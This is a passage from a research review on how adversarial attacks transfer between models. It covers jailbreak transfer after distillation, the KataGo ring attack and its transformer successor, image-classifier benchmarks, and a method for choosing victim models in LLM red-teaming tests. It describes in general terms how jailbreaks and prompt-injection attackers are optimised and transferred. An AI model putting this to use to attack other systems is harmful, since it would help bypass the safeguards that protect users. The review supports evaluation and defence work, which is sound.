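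Each student was trained for one pass over the teacher's answers to 52,000 harmless instructions. The training data also included 5,120 of the student's own refusals of harmful requests, to preserve its safety training. The teacher was never given a harmful request.

Similarity between the Gemma teacher and its Qwen student rose from 0.28 to 0.42, which means the two models went from sharing about 44 of every 100 neighbours to about 59. In the other two pairs, similarity rose by 0.10 to 0.12. Most of the increase came early in training.

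Transfer also rose after imitation. Angell and colleagues selected the jailbreaks that worked well on the student and found that their average score on the teacher was higher than before imitation in all three pairs. New attacks optimised on the trained students also transferred better than attacks optimised on the original models. The teachers never changed, so a difference in victim weakness can't explain the improvement.

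Angell and colleagues conclude that jailbreaks are "systematic exploits of shared representation spaces" and that their success reveals a deeper flaw than incomplete safety training. On this reading, models tend to represent the same inputs in similar ways, and jailbreaks exploit those similarities. The other reading is that training the student to imitate the teacher made the two models related, so attacks developed on the student began to exploit weaknesses specific to the teacher. Papernot and colleagues saw a similar effect when they trained copies of the Amazon and Google classifiers.

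The experiment supports the second reading at least as well as the first. Imitation can't have created the teacher's weaknesses, but if the student had fully shared them from the start, imitation would have added little. In a control experiment, training one Llama model to imitate another barely changed their similarity. Angell and colleagues explain that smaller models in a family often learned from a larger one or from the same data, so they were already closely related.

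The two readings predict different results on a third model. Suppose a Qwen student has learned from a Llama teacher. If the student has become more like Llama specifically, its attacks should improve against Llama models but not against Gemma. If it has moved towards an arrangement that all language models share, its attacks should improve against Gemma as well. Angell and colleagues measured transfer only to the teacher. A simpler first step would be to check whether the student's representations also became more similar to Gemma's, which requires no attacks.

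Part of the improvement might come from the 5,120 refusals rather than from similarity. The refusals may have made the students harder to break, so that only stronger jailbreaks still worked well on them, and stronger jailbreaks succeed more often on any victim. Training a second copy of each student on the same refusals and its own harmless answers would show how large this effect is. Transfer also didn't closely follow the rise in similarity during training, which is another reason for caution. Angell and colleagues suggest that the mismatch arose because they measured similarity at only one layer, while an attack's success depends on the whole model.

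Whichever reading is right, a developer can't assume its model is protected because no related model is public. An attacker could create a related model from the target's ordinary answers, without sending any suspicious requests. The evidence comes from three pairs of open models with at most 27 billion parameters, so it is uncertain how well the method would work against a much larger commercial model.

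## Can a weakness outlast a change of architecture?

Researchers can train a Go-playing program with a different architecture in the same way as an older program, then check whether a known attack on the older program also works on the new one.

### A weak player that beats a superhuman program

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid. A player captures a connected group of enemy stones by filling its last *liberty* (an empty point next to the group). KataGo was the strongest publicly available Go program when the attack was developed. It uses a convolutional network to suggest moves and estimate its chance of winning, then searches through possible continuations. How well it plays depends largely on how much it searches per move, measured in *visits*, and it is superhuman from about 128 visits.

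Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an adversary, a Go program whose only purpose was to beat KataGo. It played about a million games against fixed versions of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. It could run KataGo's network on any position to help predict KataGo's replies, but it had no access to the weights. Its training used about 14% as much computing power as KataGo's.

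To win, the adversary places a small group of stones and lets KataGo surround it, so that KataGo's stones form a closed loop. The adversary then surrounds the loop from outside and captures it. KataGo could save the loop by capturing the small group inside, which even an amateur would see. But it typically rates its chance of winning above 99% for most of the game, and often detects the danger only one move before the capture. The adversary won 97% of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits and 72% at 10 million visits.

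It otherwise plays poorly. A Go novice on the research team beat it, and on a public server it ranked around 17 kyu, a beginner's level.

Wang and colleagues also tried the adversary, without retraining, on two other superhuman programs with convolutional networks. It won 8 of 132 games (6.1%) against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 (3.5%) against ELF OpenGo. These rates may understate how vulnerable these programs are, because the adversary was still predicting its opponents' moves as if they were KataGo. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, learned the strategy from the adversary's games and used it to beat Leela Zero at 100,000 visits. Other people have since beaten ELF OpenGo, Sai and FineArt with the same strategy. FineArt is closed, but it probably has a convolutional network too.

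### Why convolution was the main suspect

David Wu, KataGo's creator, proposed an explanation in a 2023 online discussion, *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs*. Each layer of a convolutional network passes information only between neighbouring points on the board. To count the liberties of a large group, the network might therefore learn to pass a running total from stone to stone, adding the liberties next to each one.

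This works if the group is a line or a branching tree, because the count stops at the ends. In a ring, the count can continue past its starting point and include the same liberties again. KataGo might then count twelve liberties for a ring that has six, and so would not defend it.

Two observations support this explanation. David Wu found that KataGo usually judged a position correctly once he edited it to break the ring, even if the small group inside was still surrounded. He also set up ring positions for Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and another convolutional program, MiniGo, and all three badly misjudged them. Setting up the positions directly is a useful test of a shared weakness because the adversary doesn't have to lure each program into them first.

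He attributed the weakness to rarity as well as architecture. He thought large, vulnerable rings probably occur in fewer than one in 1,000 games, so a network gains little from learning a more complicated method that counts them correctly. He was over 70% confident in the two explanations combined, and said he had no idea whether a transformer would do better.

### A Go program built on a transformer

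In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this by replacing KataGo's convolutional layers with a vision transformer. A transformer can relate distant parts of the board without passing information from neighbour to neighbour.

The researchers trained the new program only on self-play games from transformer versions of it. If they had used KataGo's games, the transformer could have learned KataGo's mistakes by imitation, and a shared weakness would have been little evidence about the role of architecture.

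The program also had to be strong, since a weak one might lose to the adversary just because it plays badly. Tseng and colleagues estimate that at 32,768 visits it plays about as well as the best humans. At 65,536 visits it won two of three games against professionals.

The original adversary won 2.5% of its games against the transformer at 512 visits. After Tseng and colleagues continued its training against the transformer, it won 78% at 65,536 visits. The transformer had more search in the second test, which generally makes a program harder to beat, so the benefit of retraining is probably greater than the gap of about 75 percentage points.

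### A specific attack and a general weakness

The 78% success rate of a slightly different attack shows that the transformer has a weakness of the same kind as KataGo's. The original adversary's 2.5% success rate shows only that its way of playing was specific to KataGo, not that the transformer had largely solved the problem.

Results for other programs show how misleading unchanged transfer can be:

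| Victim | Original adversary | Re-optimised adversary |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 (the source model) | 97% | |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 0% | 65% |
| Leela Zero | 6.1% | not tested |
| ELF OpenGo | 3.5% | not tested |
| Transformer program | 2.5% | 78% |

The December 2023 version of KataGo came from the same training run as the source model, but its developers had added ring positions to the training, and it never lost to the original adversary. If we judged similarity only by whether the unmodified attack transfers, the 2022 KataGo would seem more similar to the transformer than to its successor.

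Attacks can transfer poorly between closely related models even without such a defence. Before they found the ring attack, Wang and colleagues trained an adversary that tricked KataGo into passing too early. The adversary won 99.9% of games against the latest version playing without search. As the adversary became more specialised, its win rate against a version from about a quarter of the way through KataGo's training fell to around 22%.

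A high win rate after retraining isn't enough to show that two programs share a weakness, because the adversary may have found a new one. This happened with the December 2023 KataGo. Tseng and colleagues trained another adversary from an early checkpoint that hadn't yet learned the ring attack. It won 91% of games at 512 visits by getting KataGo to give away two stones needlessly, with no ring involved.

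The adversary retrained on the transformer still uses rings, but it tends to make smaller groups inside the ring and to fill more of the board. In *Beyond the Board*, an online discussion of the results, a commenter who had suspected convolution accepted that this was wrong, but wondered whether the original form of the attack was "in some sense" convolutional. KataGo's developer replied that the attack on the transformer was still a ring attack and that the particular variant probably didn't matter much.

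The developer's view seems better supported. Pelrine also beat the transformer by hand, using an inner shape that had appeared in some of the original adversary's wins against it. As a control, Tseng and colleagues trained a smaller convolutional program in the same way as the transformer, and it was highly vulnerable to the adversary retrained against the transformer. The retrained attack therefore doesn't depend on the victim being a transformer. However, the adversary had first learned to beat KataGo, so this is not a pure test of transfer from transformers to convolutional networks.

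### Why a 2.5% win rate matters

A win rate of 2.5% would normally be weak evidence of anything, but a beginner should almost never beat a program this strong. One member of the attack team made this argument about ELF OpenGo in *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs*, using Elo ratings. Under this system, a player rated d points below an opponent should win a share of games equal to

1 / (1 + 10^(d/400))

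A win rate of 2.5% corresponds to a rating gap of about 636 points. The transformer's estimated rating is 3,863 at 32,768 visits and 3,974 at 65,536, so doubling the search added about 110 points. If each halving lowers the rating by the same amount, its rating at 512 visits would be roughly 3,200. A normal player who beat it 2.5% of the time would be rated around 2,560, not far below the 2,738 that Wang and colleagues describe as weak professional level. The extrapolation is rough, but even an error of several hundred points wouldn't make a beginner's wins plausible.

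The scores also suggest that these wins weren't lucky results in close games. The project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, shows four wins and four losses by the original adversary against the transformer. It won by between 87 and 131 points and lost by between 261 and 338. One would expect such large margins from a player that relies entirely on capturing one huge group.

The argument depends on the adversary being bad at ordinary Go. If a professional had won 2.5% of the games, we would have no reason to suspect a special weakness.

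### What the two programs still share

Tseng and colleagues conclude that convolution is not the cause of the weakness. Their experiment shows that a program can have the weakness without convolution, but convolution could still make it worse. During training, their convolutional control became vulnerable to the original adversary at a lower playing strength than the transformer did, so transformers may be slightly more robust at equal strength.

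Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, provide more evidence that architecture affects how severe the weakness is. They trained a convolutional network and a hybrid of convolutional and transformer layers on the same million human games. Each then played the original adversary 720 times from positions that already contained a ring. The adversary beat the convolutional network 70.44% of the time and the hybrid 23.91%.

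Some of this gap may reflect general strength, since the hybrid also did better in ordinary games, winning 60.9% against a set of KataGo networks compared with 53.6%. Ju and colleagues didn't retrain the adversary. The transformer program also looked safe until the adversary was retrained, so the hybrid's lower rate may not last if the same is done to it.

Despite its different architecture, the transformer program has the same inputs and output layers as KataGo, uses the same kind of search, and also learned through self-play. Tseng and colleagues regard self-play as a likely remaining cause of the weakness. A program that plays only against itself meets an opponent with the same blind spots, so neither side learns to set the trap or avoid it.

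Ju and colleagues' convolutional network learned from human games and still lost most of its games from ring positions, so self-play can't be the only way a network can acquire the weakness. Large rings are rare in human games too, so a lack of examples could explain the weakness in both cases.

But adding examples hasn't solved the problem. KataGo's developers started up to a few tenths of a percent of its training games from special positions, including some with rings. A newly retrained adversary still won 56% of games against the May 2024 version at 65,536 visits. Tseng and colleagues went much further with another copy of KataGo. In each of nine rounds, they trained it to resist the latest adversary, using that adversary as the opponent in 18% of its games, and then trained the adversary to beat it again. The final adversary still won 42% of games at 65,536 visits, because the program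 had learned to handle the rings it had met but not rings in general.

The retrained adversary beat the transformer on boards as small as 13 × 13, and the transformer misjudged a ring that the researchers built by hand on an 11 × 11 board. These results are evidence against another possible explanation, that the transformer's 16 layers were too few to process shapes that span a large board. If that were the cause, smaller boards should have been much safer. A much deeper transformer might still do better.

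The obvious next experiment is to vary the training method as well as the architecture. A tester could train a convolutional program and a transformer, each once through self-play and once against a varied population of opponents, and then retrain the adversary against each of the four with the same computing budget. If the adversary easily beat both self-play programs but neither of the others, self-play would be the likely cause. If it beat all four, the cause would more likely be something they share, such as the rarity of rings or the way neural networks generalise.

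### When a strong enough search breaks every model

Success after retraining is less informative if the same method would succeed against any victim. Retraining the adversary on the transformer took 409 GPU-days, compared with 563 for training the transformer itself. Including its original training against KataGo, the adversary had used more than four times as much computing as its victim. An attacker with that much computing might simply train a better Go player, whose wins would not show a weakness to rings, so it matters that the retrained adversary still wins with rings.

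The starting point of the search for an attack also matters. The adversary that beat the transformer had already learned the ring attack, so it was likely to find another version of it. This is a fair test of whether the transformer has the weakness, but it can't show whether rings are its easiest weakness to exploit. The nine-round version of KataGo gives some evidence on that question. An adversary that started from the early checkpoint, before the ring attack, still learned a ring attack and won 81% of games at 512 visits. It won only 4% at 4,096 visits, so a search for an attack can also largely fail.

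It would be useful to train two adversaries against the transformer, one from scratch and one starting from the KataGo attack. If the second reached the same win rate with much less computing, what it had learned from KataGo must have helped against the transformer. Without the first run, the 409 days can't show how much computing the old attack saved.

These limits matter more for image classifiers. Attacks often transfer poorly from convolutional networks to transformers, but an attacker with full access can fool almost any undefended classifier. Re-optimising the attack on the transformer would therefore nearly always work, whether or not the two models shared a particular flaw. People can recognise a ring on a Go board, but they usually can't tell whether two faint pixel patterns exploit the same weakness.

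Language models fall somewhere in between. When Yin and colleagues trained their prompt-injection attacker further against Muse-Spark-1.2, it became much more successful, but it may have switched to a different strategy. Comparing the strategies in successful attacks before and after the extra training would help settle this, much as Pelrine's study of the Go games did. Re-optimisation largely failed when Meade and colleagues attacked Llama-2-13B-Chat, which makes its successes on language models more meaningful.

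## Which victim models should a transfer test include?

If every victim model is related to the source model, a high success rate is no evidence about other model families. A test with only unrelated victims can show whether the attack works widely, but not how much belonging to the same family would have helped.

### Eight kinds of match and mismatch

Alecci, Conti and colleagues (2023), in *Your Attack Is Too DUMB*, varied the relationship between source and victim systematically. They had tried to attack large companies' models through public interfaces, and didn't know what training data, class proportions or architecture to give their source model. Their framework, DUMB (for dataset sources, model architecture and balance), treats each of these properties as either the same in source and victim or different. This gives eight cases:

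| Case | Training data | Architecture | Class balance | Victims for each source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Same | Same | Same | 1 (the source itself) |
| 2 | Same | Same | Different | 3 |
| 3 | Same | Different | Same | 2 |
| 4 | Same | Different | Different | 6 |
| 5 | Different | Same | Same | 1 |
| 6 | Different | Same | Different | 3 |
| 7 | Different | Different | Same | 2 |
| 8 | Different | Different | Different | 6 |

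They trained 72 classifiers to tell bicycles from motorbikes, cats from dogs, or men from women. For each task, they collected one set of images through Bing and another through Google, used four class ratios from 50:50 to 20:80, and fine-tuned three convolutional networks (AlexNet, ResNet-18 and VGG-11). They then tested how seven optimised attacks transferred between all the models for the same task.

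Attacks had little success across different architectures but did far better when the architectures matched, even if the training data and class balance differed. This is good evidence of a same-family advantage, because every model served equally often as source and as victim in each case. The comparison should exclude only case 1, which forms the diagonal.

The cause of the advantage is less clear. "Same architecture" here means an identical design, so the test includes no near relatives such as ResNet-18 and ResNet-50. Alecci and colleagues fine-tuned existing networks, so models with the same architecture probably also started from the same pretrained weights. Training some of the ResNets from random weights would show how much of the advantage comes from the design alone.

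As a control, the study also tests six image changes that need no source model, such as blurring the image or covering part of it with a black square. These changes beat the optimised attacks in about a quarter of the comparisons, mostly when the source and victim had different architectures. If a black square fools a victim as often as a transferred attack does, the attack's success is not evidence that the victim shares a weakness with the source.

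Two victim models may fail on the same images only because imbalanced training data made both favor the same class. For example, models trained on four times as many dogs as cats were easy to fool with pictures of cats and hard to fool with pictures of dogs. Testers should therefore report results for each class.

In *DUMB and DUMBer*, Marchiori, Alecci and colleagues (2025) extended the framework to adversarially trained models. They criticised earlier tests of this defence for using narrow and homogeneous sets of models, and used 240 victim configurations for each task. But all 240 have one of the same three architectures, which is enough to compare ten training methods but not to predict how well an attack would work on a fourth architecture.

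### Relatives under different names

*Deepfake detectors are DUMB* (Serrano, Umlil and Thomas, 2026) applied the framework to detectors of faked faces and found that architecture had a much smaller effect. The strongest attack succeeded 99.6% of the time on the detector it was made for and 89.8% on the others.

Shared architecture may explain the small drop. Serrano and colleagues followed the training methods of the benchmark *DeepfakeBench* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), which lists four of the five detectors as built on the same convolutional network, Xception. The five detectors form 20 pairs of a source and a different victim, and in 12 of these both use Xception. Reporting those 12 separately from the other eight would show whether the attack also transfers well to a different network.

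The "cross-dataset" results don't show whether different training data hinders an attacker more than a different architecture does. All the detectors had learned from the same collection of faces, and only the attacked images came from another collection. Success fell to 65.1% and 66.7% in these cases, but in the 65.1% case the source and victim were the same detector, so no mismatch between them can explain the drop. Success may have fallen because the detectors made more mistakes on the new images, since an attack that reverses a mistaken answer would count as a failure.

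It helps to widen the set of victims in steps. *The Calibrated Deepfake Trust Score (CDTS)* (2026), which isn't a transfer study, starts with Xception as its main detector, then adds a second convolutional network and finally a vision transformer from CLIP. All three were trained on face-swap forgeries. In a transfer test, this order would show where an attack stops working, although the last step changes the pretraining as well as the architecture.

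### Removing relatives before scoring

Maho, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Furon (2023), in *How to choose your best allies for a transferable attack?*, studied attackers who have no model related to the victim. They collected 48 ImageNet classifiers and, for each victim, removed the source models with a similar architecture, which left about 45 on average.

They argue that success rates are misleading because a robust source requires large distortions, which will fool a weaker victim even if the two models have no particular flaw in common. They therefore measured D, the average distortion an attack needs to fool the victim, and compared three kinds of attack:

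score = (D_query − D_transfer) / (D_query − D_white-box)

The query attack uses the victim's answers to 2,000 queries instead of a source model. If the white-box attack needs a distortion of 1 and the query attack needs 10, a transferred attack that needs 5.5 scores 0.5. A transferred attack that needs 12 is worse than the query attack and scores about −0.2.

The choice of source made a large difference. These are the scores for the best of the three transfer methods they tested:

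| How the attacker chose the source | Average score |
|---|---|
| At random | −0.16 |
| By how similar its answers were to the victim's | 0.18 |
| By how well its attacks worked on the attacker's other models | 0.38 |
| By both | 0.40 |
| Best choice in hindsight | 0.52 |

Once the victim's close relatives were excluded, the general strength of an attack was a better guide for choosing a source model than similarity to the victim. The comparison somewhat favours strength, however, because the attacker could use it to pick a different source for each image, while similarity gave only one source per victim.

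Excluding models from the victim's family is the right choice for estimating the danger from an attacker who doesn't have one. But it makes the size of the family effect impossible to measure, because that requires same-family pairs for comparison. Maho and colleagues scored those pairs separately and found values close to 0.7 within two of the families, though some pairs with very different architectures also scored well.

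Sorting by architecture can also miss models that are related in other ways. One of the best source models against all victims was a small transformer trained with distillation from another network. If that network resembled some of the victims, the source was related to them through its training.

### TA-Bench and later practice

In *Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2023) complained that papers tested too few kinds of model and compared new attacks with weak older ones. Many papers also skipped the resizing and cropping that a deployed classifier would normally apply to images. This made victims look slightly more vulnerable. Under one basic attack, their average accuracy was 86.2% without these steps and 87.8% with them.

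The TA-Bench benchmark uses ten models, including convolutional networks, transformers and an MLP-Mixer, as both sources and victims, and adds 15 more victims. It applies each victim's normal image processing and gives the average, best and worst results across sources. It provides a much stronger baseline, which reduced victims' average accuracy from 91.6% to 42.4%. Many newer attack methods added little or nothing to this baseline.

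TA-Bench shows how much the choice of victims can affect a conclusion. Li and colleagues used the same method to generate attacks on two source models, a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer, ViT-B. The table gives the average accuracy of the eight victims attacked from both sources, so lower figures mean stronger transfer.

| Victims | Attacks made on ResNet-50 | Attacks made on ViT-B |
|---|---|---|
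| VGG-19 and Inception v3 (older convolutional networks) | 5% | 32% |
| EfficientNetV2 and ConvNeXt (newer convolutional networks) | 29% | 35% |
| DeiT, BEiT and Swin (transformers) | 44% | 23% |
| MLP-Mixer | 39% | 26% |
| All eight | 30% | 29% |

ResNet-50 and the other source model are nearly equal across all eight victims, but testing only on VGG and Inception would make ResNet-50 look far better, and testing only on transformers would make it look far worse.

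The same figures give an estimate of the same-family advantage. The related source lowered accuracy by about 17 points more than the unrelated one on the convolutional victims and by 21.5 points more on the transformers, an average of 19. This is about twice the estimate from the 2026 image benchmark, which compared sources attacked with different methods. But this comparison still has only one source on each side, so a peculiarity of either model could affect the result.

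Architecture isn't a reliable guide to which models are closest. Attacks made on ViT-B fooled Swin 77% of the time and DeiT 71% of the time, even though DeiT has the same architecture as ViT-B and Swin is a different kind of transformer. Attacks made on ResNet-50 fooled DeiT and Swin equally often, so Swin doesn't seem to be easier to fool in general.

Li and colleagues tuned their attacks on the original ten models and found that their conclusions mostly held for the 15 extra victims. Excluding whole model families from tuning would make this check stricter, because settings that suit one ResNet may also suit another.

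Practice seems to have improved more for image classifiers than for language models. The 2026 image benchmark tests both convolutional networks and transformers, but some recent jailbreak studies still use small or unbalanced sets of victims. In *Diffusion LLMs are Natural Adversaries for any LLM* (2025), four of the six open victims are Llama 3 8B or fine-tuned versions of it. Keeping the base model the same is sensible for comparing defences, but it distorts averages. One attack, which makes random changes to prompts, succeeded on 100% of requests against Phi, Qwen and the original Llama, but on only 6%, 77% and 2% against the three hardened Llamas. Its average success rate is 64% if each model counts equally and 82% if each family does. The choice of average hardly matters for the paper's own attack, which succeeded at least 88% of the time on every open model.

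*Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming* (Zymet, Luo and colleagues, 2026) used three open victim models: Mistral 7B, Llama 3 70B and Llama 3.3 70B. Mixtral, which wrote the attacks, has the same developer as Mistral 7B, and Llama Guard, the main judge, has the same developer as the two Llamas. A small network learned which instructions to give Mixtral. After training against Mistral 7B, the network raised attack success on Llama 3 from 9% with random instructions to 25%. After training against Llama 3, it raised success on Mistral 7B from 25% to 56%.

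Zymet and colleagues conclude that the network learns weaknesses that the victims share. But they used the same writer and judge throughout. The network may instead have learned which instructions the writer, Mixtral, carries out well, or which answers the judge, Llama Guard, tends to flag, and either would help against any victim. Repeating the test with another writer and judge would help distinguish these explanations. The researchers could also have tested the network trained on Llama 3 against Llama 3.3, to compare transfer within a family with transfer between families.

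### A procedure for choosing victims

The first step is to list what is known about each candidate's architecture, base weights, training data and ready-made components, such as an image encoder, and about any model whose answers it learned from (distillation). Where a developer hasn't published a detail, the entry should be "undisclosed", not "unrelated". Distillation deserves particular attention because Angell and colleagues found that it improved transfer between models from different developers.

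The tester can then choose victims at several distances from the source. Suppose the source is a fine-tuned version of Llama 3 8B:

| Relationship to the source | Possible victim | What its result helps to show |
|---|---|---|
| Near relative | Another fine-tuned version of Llama 3 8B | Whether the attack survives different fine-tuning |
| Distant relative | Llama 3.3 70B, or a Qwen model trained on Llama's answers | Whether the effect extends to the same developer or to distilled models |
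| Stranger | A model with separate weights and no known common teacher | Whether the attack works outside the family |

The test needs sources and victims from each of several families to distinguish a family effect from the effect of weak victims. Four families with two models each are a reasonable minimum, because the shuffling test can then give a p-value as low as about 1%.

The families should also overlap in robustness, which the tester can check with attacks from a source unrelated to any of the victims. If success rates range from 10% to 50% across the models in one family and from 15% to 60% in another, the families are comparable. If the ranges are 40% to 70% and 1% to 3%, the estimated family effect will depend heavily on whether the tester measures it in percentage points or odds, so it would be better to replace some victims. Re-optimising the attack against a victim that resists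 unchanged transfer can show whether that victim is also hard to attack directly.

The tester should keep at least one whole model family out of attack development. That family shouldn't be used to tune settings, select prompts or decide when to stop. If the tester changes the attack after seeing that family's results, a new family has to take its place.

The attack-writing model and the judge should come from outside the families being tested. If that isn't possible, the tester can use two writers from different families and two judges from different families, and try every combination. A family effect that appears with only one writer or one judge probably comes from that model.

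### Ten victims, seven from one base model

Suppose a test has ten victims. Seven are fine-tuned versions of one base model, A, and the other three come from separate families, B, C and D. The tester compares two invented attacks, one made on a relative of A and the other on a relative of B:

| | Attack made on a relative of A | Attack made on a relative of B |
|---|---|---|
| Each of the seven A victims | 60% | 30% |
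| The B victim | 20% | 60% |
| The C victim | 20% | 30% |
| The D victim | 20% | 30% |
| Average over the ten models | 48% | 33% |
| Average over the four families | 30% | 37.5% |
| Average over unrelated families | 20% | 30% |

The first attack has the higher average over the ten models, at (7 × 60 + 3 × 20) / 10 = 48%. If the tester instead averages the seven A victims into a single family score, the first attack's average over the four families is (60 + 20 + 20 + 20) / 4 = 30%. The second attack has a higher family average, and it also does better on families unrelated to its source. The first attack had the higher model average only because the tester included so many models from its source's family.

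The right average depends on what the test is meant to predict. If seven in ten products really are built on A, the average over models is a fair estimate of the danger to a randomly chosen product. The average over families better predicts success against a new family, and the average over unrelated families is better still if the new family has no connection to the source.

Seven similar victims also provide less evidence than seven independent ones. If r is the correlation between the results of models in the same family, n models are worth about

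n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

independent models. With r = 0.9, the seven A victims are worth 7 / 6.4, or about 1.1. An eighth would add almost nothing, while a victim from a new family would add nearly one. The margin of error for a claim about families should therefore reflect four families, however many models or prompts the tester used.

### Closed models and tests of ancestry

A closed model is hard to place in any of these groups because its developer may not disclose its architecture, training data or teacher models. A tester can't assume that it is unrelated to the source model, so it is safer to report closed models separately, as victims of unknown family. A successful attack on one shows that the attack threatens a real product, but it isn't clear evidence of transfer between families. For example, the diffusion study's attack succeeded on 53% of requests against ChatGPT-5, but this could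 reflect a shared weakness or overlapping training data.

Failures are hard to interpret too, because a filter may block a request before it reaches the model or block the answer afterwards, and the user often can't tell which. The developer can also change the filter or the model during a study, so testers should run the attacks in random order and repeat a fixed set of harmless requests, plain harmful requests and older attacks at the beginning and end. If the results for this set change, testers shouldn't compare attacks from different stages of the study.

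Tests of model provenance, also called *fingerprinting*, can provide some evidence of a model's ancestry. Researchers developed them mainly to detect stolen models. A tester sends the same inputs to two models and measures how closely their answers match. Many methods use adversarial examples, but the one Maho and colleagues used needs only the labels that the two models give to about 200 ordinary images.

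Ordinary inputs are the better choice for measuring similarity in research on transfer, because measuring it by transfer would be circular. The similarity score also needs a baseline, since two unrelated classifiers that each classify 90% of images correctly must agree on at least 80% of them. Shared mistakes are more informative, but models may also make the same mistakes because an image is ambiguous or because they learned from the same data. The tester should compare the score with scores for pairs of models known to be related and pairs with no known connection, ideally of similar accuracy.

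A high score on a provenance test can show that two models behave more alike than unrelated models usually do, but not whether they share weights, training data or a teacher, or which came first. A low score doesn't prove that they are unrelated, because further training or a filter can hide a common origin. Provenance tests are therefore most useful for finding suspicious pairs. The tester can then repeat the analysis with these pairs treated as related and see whether the conclusion changes.

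### What a paper should report

To let others check for self-bias, a paper should give:

- the known ancestry of every source, victim, attack-writing model and judge, with undisclosed entries marked as such
- the reason for including each victim, and which victims the researchers used while developing the attack
- the full transfer matrix, with the diagonal marked and the number of attacks and attempts in each cell
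- how the researchers selected the attacks, and whether they reused them unchanged or adapted them to each victim
- each victim's failure rate without an attack, and under a control attack that needs no source model
- averages over models and over families, with a margin of error based on the number of families
- the judge's error rate against human labels, separately for related and unrelated pairs of source and victim
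- the version, settings and test dates of each closed model, with the results of the repeated control set

Researchers should also release the result of each attack on each victim, even if they need to withhold the attack text. Others could then regroup the models if the stated ancestry turns out to be wrong. For example, with these results for the deepfake detectors, anyone could separate the pairs that share Xception from those that don't.
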